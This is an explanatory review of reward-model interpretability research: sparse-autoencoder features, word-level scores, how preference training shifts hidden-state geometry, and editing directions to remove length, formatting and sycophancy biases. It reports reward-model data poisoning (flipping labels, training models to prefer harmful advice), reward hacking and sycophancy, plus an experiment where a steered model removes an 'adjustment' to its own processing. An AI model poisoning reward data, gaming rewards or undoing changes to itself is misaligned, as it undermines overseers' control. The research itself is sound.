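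One of the responses that strongly activated the feature was the preferred reply in a case about classism. The feature may respond to replies that discuss harm in order to reject it, in which case its description gets the topic right but the stance wrong. GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched people's for more than 80% of 500 random features, but both rated relevance to safety, which does not distinguish promoting harm from opposing it.

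The method uses the sign of s to decide whether a feature counts as safe, so it can work despite a misleading description. Shi and colleagues used 32 safety features to score each training pair, then removed the 4% with the lowest scores and trained again. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for a 1-billion-parameter reward model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively. The scores can also identify the pairs whose labels an attacker would need to reverse to damage a reward model's judgement of safety.

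*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selects 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. It measures a hidden state's position along each feature's direction and feeds the 256 results into a small neural network, which produces the score. The table shows the network's accuracy on three datasets with these inputs and with other inputs from the same layer of Gemma-2-9B.

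| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions along selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Positions along random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate than the selected ones. A large enough set of directions, even a random one, seems to capture most of the information about these preferences. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter. The selected directions had a small advantage over the whole hidden state when Liu and colleagues used the reward model to filter a chatbot's training data. On SafeRLHF, for example, the resulting chatbot scored 79.9% with the selected directions and 78.7% with the whole hidden state.

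### Scores for similar words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined reward models using only their scores. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. Because the vocabularies contain synonyms and several spellings of the same word, the results offer a check on whether similar replies receive similar scores.

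The table compares two reward models from the same developer.

| Reply | Gemma 2, 2B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | 3.25 |
| Love | 4.28 | 2.67 |
| love | 4.31 to 4.34 | 2.28 |

(The Gemma model has two scores for "love" because its vocabulary includes the word with and without a space in front.)

The Gemma model gives the spellings similar scores. The largest gap is 0.28, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a 57% probability that the higher-scoring spelling is preferred. The Llama model scores "LOVE" 0.97 higher than "love", a 72% probability, although the words mean the same. It also scores ".life", written with a full stop as in computer code, at 3.00, above both "Love" and "love".

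Near-synonyms can also score alike. The Gemma model gives 3.92 to both "bliss" and "JOY", and 4.47 to "felicity". But the published lists contain only the highest and lowest scores, so they overstate the agreement. Lower-case "joy" is not among the Gemma model's highest scores, which implies it scored below the list's cut-off of 3.86.

Reward models may also score a common word higher than a rarer synonym. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative a word is, more common words still scored significantly higher in five of the ten models.

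At the bottom of the lists, words with very different meanings have similar scores. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring replies are mostly slurs and words for violence, but they also include "blacks" and "pathologist", both at −9.25. The Llama model gives "homosexual" −10.93, "jihadists" −11.06 and "homosexuals" −11.31, close to its scores for meaningless fragments of code. In experiments with longer replies, Christian and colleagues also found low scores for references to Black people and Jews.

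They suggest that groups like these appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected replies used for training. This could affect other replies too, because training on a rejected reply also tends to lower the scores of replies with similar hidden states. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive text, its hidden state may resemble that of the abusive text, and a neutral mention of the group could also score lower. Ranking similar items alike is harmful in such cases because the similarity comes from the contexts in which a word appears.

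The study compared words and scores but did not examine hidden states, so it doesn't show whether the Llama model places "LOVE" and "love" far apart. Their scores differ by 0.97, so their final hidden states must be at least 0.97/‖w‖ apart, where w is the reward head's weight vector. All ten models are open, so researchers could measure these distances and compare them with the score gaps.

Such a comparison would have to keep the prompt fixed. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, many tokens scored badly for both prompts and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both, so the ranking did not simply reverse. Two words that score similarly as the best thing ever may therefore score very differently as the worst.

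## What preference training changes in the geometry

Retraining a reward model tests more directly whether geometry follows ranking, because researchers can run the same replies through the model before and after its ranking changes. Puri and Prakash did this with two open reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B.

Each run used 1,000 pairs of replies to people seeking advice, either all medical or all financial. In each pair, one reply was sound and the other was plausible but harmful, and the researchers labelled the harmful one as preferred. As a control, they trained each model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both replies were sound and the label favoured the politer one. They tested every version on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful advice from eight domains. A different language model wrote these pairs, so a reward model could not do well just by recognising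 the style of its training data.

The original models preferred the sound reply in all 799 pairs. The Llama model preferred the harmful reply in 87.6% of pairs after training on harmful medical advice, in 97.6% after training on harmful financial advice, and in only 9.5% after the politeness control. (The paper also gives 95.5% for the financial run, but its results for the eight domains average 97.6%.) The corresponding Qwen results were similar, at 91.5%, 95.7% and 7.3%.

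The reversal did not extend to every kind of harm. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the two harmful runs lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 11.0 and 6.6 percentage points, but accuracy stayed at or above 85%. For eight general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of answer pairs after the medical run and 36.9% after the financial one.

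### Closer together, but in which order?

For each pair, Puri and Prakash compared the two hidden states that the reward head reads. They also measured the angle between the reward head and the average hidden state for each kind of reply. The table shows the results for the Llama model.

| Version | Angle between the two replies | Angle from head to sound replies | Angle from head to harmful replies | Average lead of the sound reply | Pairs reversed |
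|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6° | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 | 0% |
| Politeness control | 4.0° | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 | 9.5% |
| Harmful medical advice | 3.5° | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 | 87.6% |
| Harmful financial advice | 4.0° | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 | 97.6% |

The score is a dot product, so it depends on two lengths and an angle:

score = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α

Here α is the angle between the reward head w and the hidden state h. The head's length stayed at about 0.99, and the average hidden states had lengths of 144 to 146 in every version, so changes in α account for nearly all the changes in score. The head turned by less than half a degree, although training could have moved it freely.

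In the original model, the average sound reply scores 0.99 × 145 × cos 77.9°, or about 30, and the average harmful reply scores about −7, which gives the lead of 37. After the politeness control, both kinds of reply are nearly at right angles to the head. The sound replies score about 0.1 and the harmful ones about −2.9, so the sound replies still score higher, but only by 3. After the medical run, the sound replies score about 0 and the harmful ones about 2.6.

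The control and the medical run brought the replies together by almost the same amount but produced opposite rankings, because harmful replies ended up 91.1° from the head in the control and 89.0° after the medical run. This rotation of about two degrees moved them from one side of the sound replies to the other.

The angle between two replies could never have revealed their order, because it is the same whichever reply we name first. More generally, suppose we replace every hidden state h with

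h − 2 (w · h / w · w) w

Reflecting the space across the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to the reward model's weight vector w preserves every distance and angle between replies but changes the sign of every score (if the model adds no constant). A reward model could therefore reverse its entire ranking without changing which replies lie close together.

The distance between two replies' hidden states limits how far one can lead the other in score. Two hidden states of length 146 are about 70 apart at an angle of 27.6° but only about 10 apart at 4°. With a head of length 0.99, their scores can differ by at most about 69 in the first case and 10 in the second. The compression therefore explains why the leads became small, but not which reply was ahead.

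The compression also came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference in angle to the head between the two kinds of reply had shrunk by 70% in Llama and 60% in Qwen. Yet Llama still ranked the sound reply higher in at least 92% of pairs, and Qwen in at least 99%. This order doesn't prove that a reversal requires compression. Puri and Prakash suggest testing whether it does with a training run that preserves the original score gaps.

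They attribute the compression to narrow preference training in general, since the politeness control produced it too. Another possible cause is a penalty, included in all the runs, that keeps scores centred on zero. In its usual form, the penalty is a coefficient (here 0.01) times the square of the two scores' sum. For two sound replies that each score 30, it would be 0.01 × 60² = 36, whereas the preference loss is only 0.69 when the model rates two replies equally. The penalty could therefore have caused most of the movement of scores towards zero at the start of the control run. Repeating the control without the penalty would show whether it caused the compression.

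Most of the difference between sound and harmful advice also remained elsewhere in the model. When hidden states were averaged over the whole reply, the angle in Llama fell only from 28.8° to between 22° and 24°. The large compression occurred at the one token the head reads.

The control was not perfectly matched to the harmful runs, because its politer replies were also longer, less specific and more hedged. The harmful replies in the test contained more hedging than the sound ones, which may explain some of the 9.5%. The main results came from training a small set of added weights. When the researchers updated all of the Llama model's weights instead, the control reversed 19.4% of pairs and the medical run 92.6%, so the contrast was still large.

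### The same pairs in chat models

Puri and Prakash also used the harmful pairs to train the chat models from which the two reward models came. They tried two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example replies, in this case the harmful ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both replies in a pair and needs no separate reward model. It trains the chat model as an implicit reward model, applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the score

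β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model now gives reply y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and β is a constant.

The researchers compared the replies' average log-probability per token to see which reply each chat model favoured. The table gives ranges across the medical and financial runs.

| Model and training | Pairs in which the harmful reply is more probable | Angle between the two replies |
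|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 25% | 19° |
| Llama, SFT | 54–56% | 8–9° |
| Llama, DPO | 67–71% | 51–56° |
| Qwen, original | 23% | 19° |
| Qwen, SFT | 46–47% | 17–18° |
| Qwen, DPO | 30–31% | 26–27° |

In Llama, both SFT and DPO made the harmful reply more probable than the sound one in most pairs, but SFT reduced the angle between the two replies' representations and DPO greatly increased it. Similar changes in ranking can therefore accompany opposite changes in angle. The evidence for DPO comes only from Llama, because in Qwen the sound reply was more probable in about 70% of pairs after DPO.

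An angle at the last token is also harder to interpret in a chat model than in a reward model, because a reward head uses only that token's hidden state, whereas the probability of a reply depends on the hidden states at all of its tokens. Neither measure predicts what a chat model will write. When the researchers asked the chat models general questions, 1.2% to 8% of the answers were misaligned after SFT and none of the 800 were after DPO, even though DPO had changed Llama's ranking more.

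### Values that come from the base model

A language model learns to favour some words over others before preference training begins. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this survives in reward models. It follows up earlier work on single-word replies, in which the Gemma reward model favoured forms of "Love" and the Llama one, trained on the same data, favoured forms of "Freedom".

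Ten leading reward models scored words from lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad values. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". The models scored each word as an answer to 54 prompts, half about something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half about something bad. On the positive prompts, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, so neither group simply scored the same words higher whatever the question.

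Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. It appeared in the probabilities the models gave to 82 of the words, both before and after chat training.

To search the whole vocabulary instead of a chosen list, they treated the difference between the two chat models as a reward. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, then log(q/p) has the same form as the DPO score, with Gemma as the original model and Llama as the retrained one. But this ratio can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

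½ (p + q) log(q/p)

A token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted value of only a few billionths. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest weighted value among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

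The existing reward models had different training histories, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed early on, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

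That figure may not apply more widely. In another experiment, reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training also included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have helped preserve its preferences.

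The study measured scores and probabilities, so it does not show which features of the hidden states carry the bias. The bias may arise through the effect described earlier, in which each training pair also shifts the scores of other replies, depending on their dot products with that pair. Few people compare "freedom" with "love" as complete replies, so the scores of these words must come mostly from comparisons between other texts. If Llama and Gemma place the words near different texts, the same training data would lead them to rank the words differently. Researchers could test this by checking whether the base model's dot products predict which words' scores rise most in the first training steps.

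### When valence begins to guide choice

Base models can start with different tendencies, and a single model can also contain a distinction long before it affects the model's choices. Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied this for valence in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They computed a direction from the difference between the average hidden states for short pleasant and unpleasant passages about states such as relief and dread.

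In each session, the model wrote several descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", then chose which one to continue in. The researchers steered the model by adding the valence direction to its hidden states while it processed the text about one zone, and stopped steering before the choice. In the strictest version, the model had written all the text without steering, and the words were identical in every condition. Steering could then affect the choice only through the key–value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones.

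In Ai2's OLMo-2-32B and four of the other six models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect, and random directions of the same length had much smaller effects. In the three models tested with text about another person's visits, steering had about the same effect. The direction therefore seems to represent the zone as good or bad rather than record an experience of the model's own.

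Ai2 has published OLMo-2-32B at four stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could trace when the hidden effect of steering on choice appeared. They gave every version the same transcripts, which the final model had written under steering, and applied the same valence direction. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, still small after SFT, and close to its final size after DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced it slightly. The effect of the transcripts' wording grew in the same way.

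The direction itself hardly moved between training stages. The directions computed separately for the base and final versions had a cosine similarity of 0.995, an angle of less than 6°. Those computed before and after DPO were only about 1° apart. DPO therefore seems to have connected an existing distinction to the model's choices rather than created it.

A similar result could occur if DPO made the model more confident in all its choices. The researchers measured choice as a difference in log-probability, so greater confidence would increase the measured effect of the same steering. The wording effect grew at the same time, which is consistent with this explanation. Comparing the effects of random or unrelated directions at each stage would help distinguish a new link between valence and choice from a general increase in confidence. The result also comes from only one series of models.

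In another experiment, the final OLMo model could call a tool that removed an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 7% under random steering and 4% to 5% under positive steering. When it could add positive steering itself, it did so in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% in which it used the tool without having been steered. Here the steering also affected what the model wrote, so it may have been reacting to its own negative wording.

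### How training methods differ

A stable direction with a growing effect on choice is one of several ways in which training can change behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, separate them with the formula

P(behaviour) = σ(β · (z + τ)), where z = Uᵀh

U is a small subspace linked to the behaviour, h is a vector of internal activity, and z is the position of h in U. The readout β and threshold τ determine how z affects the output. Training "rewrites" the geometry if it moves U, and "reweights" it if U stays fixed but β, τ or the typical values of z change. By this definition, the OLMo result looks like reweighting.

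Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to be either more or less repetitive, and either more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they selected the units in the model's feed-forward blocks that best predicted it, then found the main directions of variation among those units. SFT rotated the subspace spanned by these directions by 25° on average, and DPO rotated it by less than 8°. When DPO followed SFT, the subspace ended up 29° to 36° from where it started, so DPO did not undo SFT's rotation.

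However, DPO may have moved the subspace less because it changed the model's behaviour less. The DPO run meant to raise sycophancy and the one meant to lower it finished with similar scores, at 0.37 and 0.34 on one measure and 0.47 and 0.44 on the other. The two SFT runs finished much further apart, at 0.89 and 0.44 on the first measure and 0.65 and 0.33 on the second.

SFT may also have changed the subspace less than "rewriting" suggests. After SFT, the original subspace still separated sycophantic examples from others 81% to 97% as well as the new subspace did. The evidence for reweighting is weaker still, because the estimated changes in position and readout varied with the behaviour and the measurement method.

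In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about DPO. They applied six training methods to three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to tell preferred replies from rejected ones using the difference between their hidden states.

| Method | How it uses preferences | Accuracy of linear probes |
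|---|---|---|
| KTO | Labels single replies as desirable or undesirable | Higher |
| GRPO | Rewards a sampled reply relative to others for the same prompt | Higher |
| PPO | Uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each reply | Little change |
| SimPO | Compares pairs, without the original model as a reference | Little change |
| DPO | Compares pairs, with the original model as a reference | Lower in Llama and Qwen |
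| ORPO | Adds a comparison of pairs to SFT | Lower in Llama and Qwen |

Sinha and colleagues also learned a set of features shared by each model's versions before and after training, with a separate direction for each feature in each version. DPO rotated many of the shared features, while ORPO weakened them. They suggest that optimising pairwise comparisons directly, rather than as part of repeated sampling and improvement, disrupts the existing representation of preference. But SimPO also optimises pairs directly, and it left the probes about as accurate as before.

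Lower probe accuracy after ORPO may just reflect a damaged model. On a benchmark of general conversation, ORPO reduced Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. DPO slightly raised both scores, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its effect. The methods also used different versions of the training data, which may explain some of the differences between them. The study did not intervene on the hidden states, so a less accurate probe doesn't show that the model used the information less.

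The fall in probe accuracy after DPO is compatible with the wider angles that Puri and Prakash found. A linear probe needs preferred replies to differ from rejected ones in a consistent direction. If DPO moves the two replies in each pair apart, but in a direction that varies from pair to pair, the angles widen while a single probe becomes less accurate.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use, as the participation ratio does, but with a different formula. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along the main axes, the effective rank is

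exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

The effective rank is 2 when two axes have equal variance and about 1.4 when the variance is split 90% to 10%. In Tülu 3.1, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, it rose during SFT and again during DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rise during DPO fits the widening angles in the other Llama model. Li and colleagues point out that the DPO loss resembles contrastive learning, which trains networks to separate matching from non-matching examples.

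In one study, SFT raised the effective rank in Tülu, and in the other it narrowed the angle between sound and harmful advice in Llama. These results are compatible because effective rank describes the spread of texts in general, and two kinds of advice can move closer together while texts as a whole spread out.

The widest axes may also matter little for a particular task. When Li and colleagues removed the ten widest axes from the hidden states of OLMo-2 7B, accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5%. If the same is true of preferences, training could change a model's preference ranking with little effect on its effective rank, or the reverse.

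These studies agree most clearly that DPO can change a model's behaviour without moving the directions linked to that behaviour very far. This holds for valence in OLMo-2-32B. It also holds for repetition and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, though there is doubt about how much the behaviour changed. The main exception is the rotation of features that Sinha and colleagues found in smaller models. Model size may explain the difference, but so may the starting point, because their models had already been through chat training, while Wang and colleagues started from a base model. A fairer comparison would start every method from the same model, stop each run once it had changed the ranking by the same amount, and then measure how far the hidden states had moved.

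## Changing a ranking by editing directions

Retraining changes a reward model's ranking by adjusting many weights, with side effects that are hard to predict. If developers know which direction in the hidden states causes a problem, such as a preference for long answers, they can remove that direction from the reward head without changing the rest of the model.

### Removing one direction

Any reward head w has a part that lies along a chosen direction C and a part at right angles to it. The part along C is

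(w · C / C · C) C

Subtracting λ times this part gives an edited head:

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

Its dot product with C is

w′ · C = w · C − λ (w · C) = (1 − λ)(w · C)

At λ = 1 this is zero, so moving a reply along C no longer affects its score. Smaller values of λ weaken the effect, and values above 1 reverse it.

Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state is length, the second is correctness, and w = (3, 4). A long wrong answer at (5, 1) scores 3 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 19, and a short right answer at (1, 3) scores 15, so the wrong answer ranks higher. To remove length, we take C = (1, 0), which gives w · C = 3 and C · C = 1. With λ = 1, the head becomes (0, 4). The wrong answer then scores 4 and the right one scores 12. The table adds two more answers and other values of λ.

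| λ | Head | Long wrong (5, 1) | Short right (1, 3) | Long right (5, 3) | Short wrong (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 19 | 15 | 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 4) | 11.5 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | −11 | 9 | −3 | 1 |

The short right answer scores higher than the long wrong one once λ exceeds 1/3. At λ = 2, the head penalises length so heavily that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long right one.

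Removing C from the final hidden states and keeping the old head gives exactly the same scores, because

w′ · h = w · (h − λ (C · h / C · C) C)

Only one of the two edits changes the distance between the answers. The answers at (5, 1) and (1, 3) start about 4.5 apart. Editing the head leaves them there, while editing the hidden states moves them to (0, 1) and (0, 3), which are 2 apart. Both edits give scores of 4 and 12, so an edit that corrects a ranking isn't evidence that the ranking depends on the overall distance between answers.

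If the edit changes the scores, the score depended on C, since the edit would do nothing if w · C were zero. But this doesn't prove that C represents only length. We know that in the example only because we defined the coordinates.

### Finding the direction for an attribute

In a real reward model, researchers have to find a direction before they can edit it. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) find directions for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each of about 54,000 pairs of replies, they subtract the rejected reply's hidden state from the preferred reply's. They then train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from a limited number of active coordinates.

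Liu and colleagues reserve one coordinate for each attribute before training, rather than working out afterwards what each feature means. The length coordinate, for example, must track the difference in word count between the two replies, and must rise when a rewrite lengthens a reply and fall when a rewrite shortens it. A separate coordinate captures changes common to all the rewrites, so that these aren't counted as changes in length or confidence.

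On held-out pairs, the correlation between a coordinate and its attribute averaged 0.55. An ordinary autoencoder reached 0.26, even when the researchers picked its best-matching coordinate for each attribute. Training without the measured differences reduced the correlation to 0.17, and training without the rewrites reduced the share of rewrites that moved the coordinate in the right direction from 99% to 75%. A coordinate with a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in its attribute, so the labels are approximate.

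The obvious direction to remove would be the coordinate's decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the coordinate is active. Liu and colleagues use the covariance between the hidden state h and the coordinate's activation z instead:

C = Cov(h, z)

Each entry of C measures how strongly one entry of the hidden state varies with the attribute. The covariance between the edited score and the attribute is then

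Cov(w′ · h, z) = w′ · Cov(h, z) = w′ · C

which is zero at λ = 1. Removing this direction makes the score uncorrelated with z on the data that supplied C. Removing the decoder vector gives no such guarantee, for the same reason that perpendicular reward heads can give correlated scores.

Averaged over five reward models, a single edit along the covariance direction raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on three benchmarks, while an edit along the decoder vector raised it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. In four of the five models, the decoder edit changed accuracy by less than a point on every benchmark, perhaps because the decoder vectors were nearly at right angles to the reward head, so the edit had little to remove.

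### Limiting the damage

Liu and colleagues try 12 values of λ for each attribute, from 0.125 to 2. They keep the value that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. If no value meets this condition, they don't edit that attribute.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes once by how strongly the original scores vary with each attribute and again by how much each attribute's edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. This requires the replies and their scores, but not data on which replies people preferred. One version applies only the top-ranked edit. The other combines up to four edits, and the 2-point limit applies to the combined edit.

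The table shows average accuracy for the five models. The retrained versions used the better of two methods that fine-tune the whole reward model on extra pairs.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

Combining edits therefore gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than retraining did on any of the benchmarks.

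The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is also the hardest to interpret. The benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs of replies in which people preferred the shorter one, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter reply would score 100%, so a higher score could mean that an edit removed a bias toward longer replies or that it reversed the bias. For one reward model, the combined edit used λ = 1.5 for length, which goes past the point of zero correlation. An accuracy of 50.8% is also still no better than guessing.

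The 2-point limit is the main protection against such overcorrection, but it can also reduce the gain in accuracy. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, full removal (λ = 1) would have raised accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard by 22.8 points instead of 9.2, but it presumably harmed performance on the held-out pairs more than the limit allows.

### Removing formatting from hidden states

Formatting is easier to isolate than most attributes, because the symbols for headings, lists and bold text can be removed from a reply without changing its words. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had a language model write 500 replies, each with and without these symbols. They used existing sparse autoencoders, with 131,072 features per layer, to find ten features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers. When a reward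 model scores a new reply, the method converts the model's early-layer hidden states into features, sets the ten to zero, and converts the result back into hidden states.

Unlike a head edit, editing autoencoder features introduces reconstruction error. An autoencoder never rebuilds a hidden state exactly, so scores change even when no features are removed. In the first ten layers, reconstruction alone shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. In later layers the error grew by orders of magnitude, so Sun and colleagues edited only the first ten. A shift affects the ranking only if it differs between competing replies. Measuring accuracy after reconstruction, with no features removed, would show how much the error affects the ranking.

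The results on all of RM-Bench show both the benefits and the drawbacks of removing formatting. The table gives accuracy averaged over six reward models.

| Formatting in the pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the correct reply (Easy) | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| The same for both (Normal) | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Favours the wrong reply (Hard) | 46.2 | 53.5 |

The edit raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard pairs and lowered it by 5.1 on Easy ones, so overall accuracy rose by only about half a point. We should expect a loss on Easy pairs if the models had been relying on formatting to help get them right. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 30, which suggests that most of the models' sensitivity to style remained. Liu and colleagues report only the Hard pairs from RM-Bench, so a similar loss on Easy ones would not appear in their results.

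Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states, without an autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. They blame entanglement, meaning that the difference mixes formatting with quality, and conclude that sparse features are necessary. But subtracting too much could explain part of the drop. In the Skywork reward model, accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy pairs and rose to 81.5% on Hard ones, as if the model now scored plain text higher. Each layer passes its hidden state to the next, so subtracting the difference in several layers can remove the same information repeatedly.

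The ten features may also do more than detect formatting. One of them responds to the underscores and asterisks that mark emphasis, but its automatic description refers to Python data structures and functions, and most of its strongest examples come from technical writing. Removing it could therefore affect how the model scores programming answers, and the improvement on Hard pairs would not show whether it did.

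### Biases that resist removal

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested simpler directions on several biases in five reward models. They calculated C as the difference between two average hidden states, such as those of wordy and concise correct answers to the same maths questions. They then removed C from the final hidden state. For a linear head, this is equivalent to the head edit above.

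The table shows results for one of the five models, a Llama-based reward model from Ai2. The uncertainty test adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and measures how much less often those answers then score higher than wrong ones. In the sycophancy test, the user suggests an answer. Harmful agreement means the model chooses correctly without the suggestion but switches to a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Helpful agreement means the model chooses wrongly without the suggestion but switches to the correct answer when the user suggests it.

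| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the correct answer is concise | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Accuracy when the correct answer is wordy | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Harmful agreement with the user | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpful agreement with the user | 78.0% | 19.6% |

(The sycophancy figures come from one of four datasets, BigBench.)

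The edit mostly removed the length and uncertainty biases. This model's length bias was a penalty on long answers. Fein and colleagues found the same penalty in the other recent models and suggest that efforts to stop reward models from favouring length had gone too far. An older model built on DeBERTa favoured long answers. The edit cut its accuracy on wordy correct answers from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its 45.8% on concise ones, so its earlier accuracy had come from favouring length rather than recognising correct maths. Position bias, which favours answers listed in a certain place, fell substantially in the DeBERTa model but only slightly or not at all in some of the others.

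Removing the sycophancy direction often reduced harmful agreement, but it also reduced helpful agreement in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. If both kinds lie along nearly the same direction, removing that direction must weaken both.

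The researchers also class sensitivity to model style as resistant to editing. Every reward model gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but some were much stronger, such as 0.37 between one reward model's scores and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for this resistance is weaker than for sycophancy. A linear classifier detected style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered the AUC to 0.53 to 0.62. A single direction therefore seems to hold much of what a linear method can detect, though removing it might still harm the ranking.

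### An attribute tied to quality

Sycophancy is an extreme case of a common problem. Suppose that longer answers also tend to be more correct, so the covariance direction for length is (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Removing it from the head (3, 4) leaves (−1, 2). The score is now uncorrelated with length, but only because a penalty on length cancels the credit that long answers get for being correct. The score of a long, correct answer at (5, 3) falls from 27 to 1, while that of a short, partly correct answer at (1, 2) falls from 11 to 3, so the short answer now ranks higher.

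Fein and colleagues found a similar effect with confidence. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence more often on questions they could answer correctly. Removing the confidence directions from Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model raised the correlation between preferring high confidence and answering correctly from 0.18 to 0.39. In its Llama-based counterpart, fully removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The researchers suggest that these directions contain information about correctness in less biased models.

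Their remedy is to adjust the strength for each model. Removing half kept the Llama-based model's correlation at 0.35, while a strength of 1.5 reduced it to about zero in both models. Liu and colleagues' accuracy limit serves the same purpose. Both remedies reduce the damage but don't separate the attribute from quality, so some of the bias may have to stay.

### One bias along several directions

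A single edit can also remove too little. Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to separate wordy from concise answers, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. In the Ai2 model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, about chance, so one direction held nearly all the linear information about length. In Skywork's smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so the score could still depend on length through the remaining directions.

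*HARVE* (2026) describes a head edit that removes a subspace linked to reward hacking, in which responses earn high scores without being good. Across eight reward models, removing the full subspace worked better than removing only the directions for style or for particular kinds of hacking. This supports the idea that several directions jointly carry these failures.

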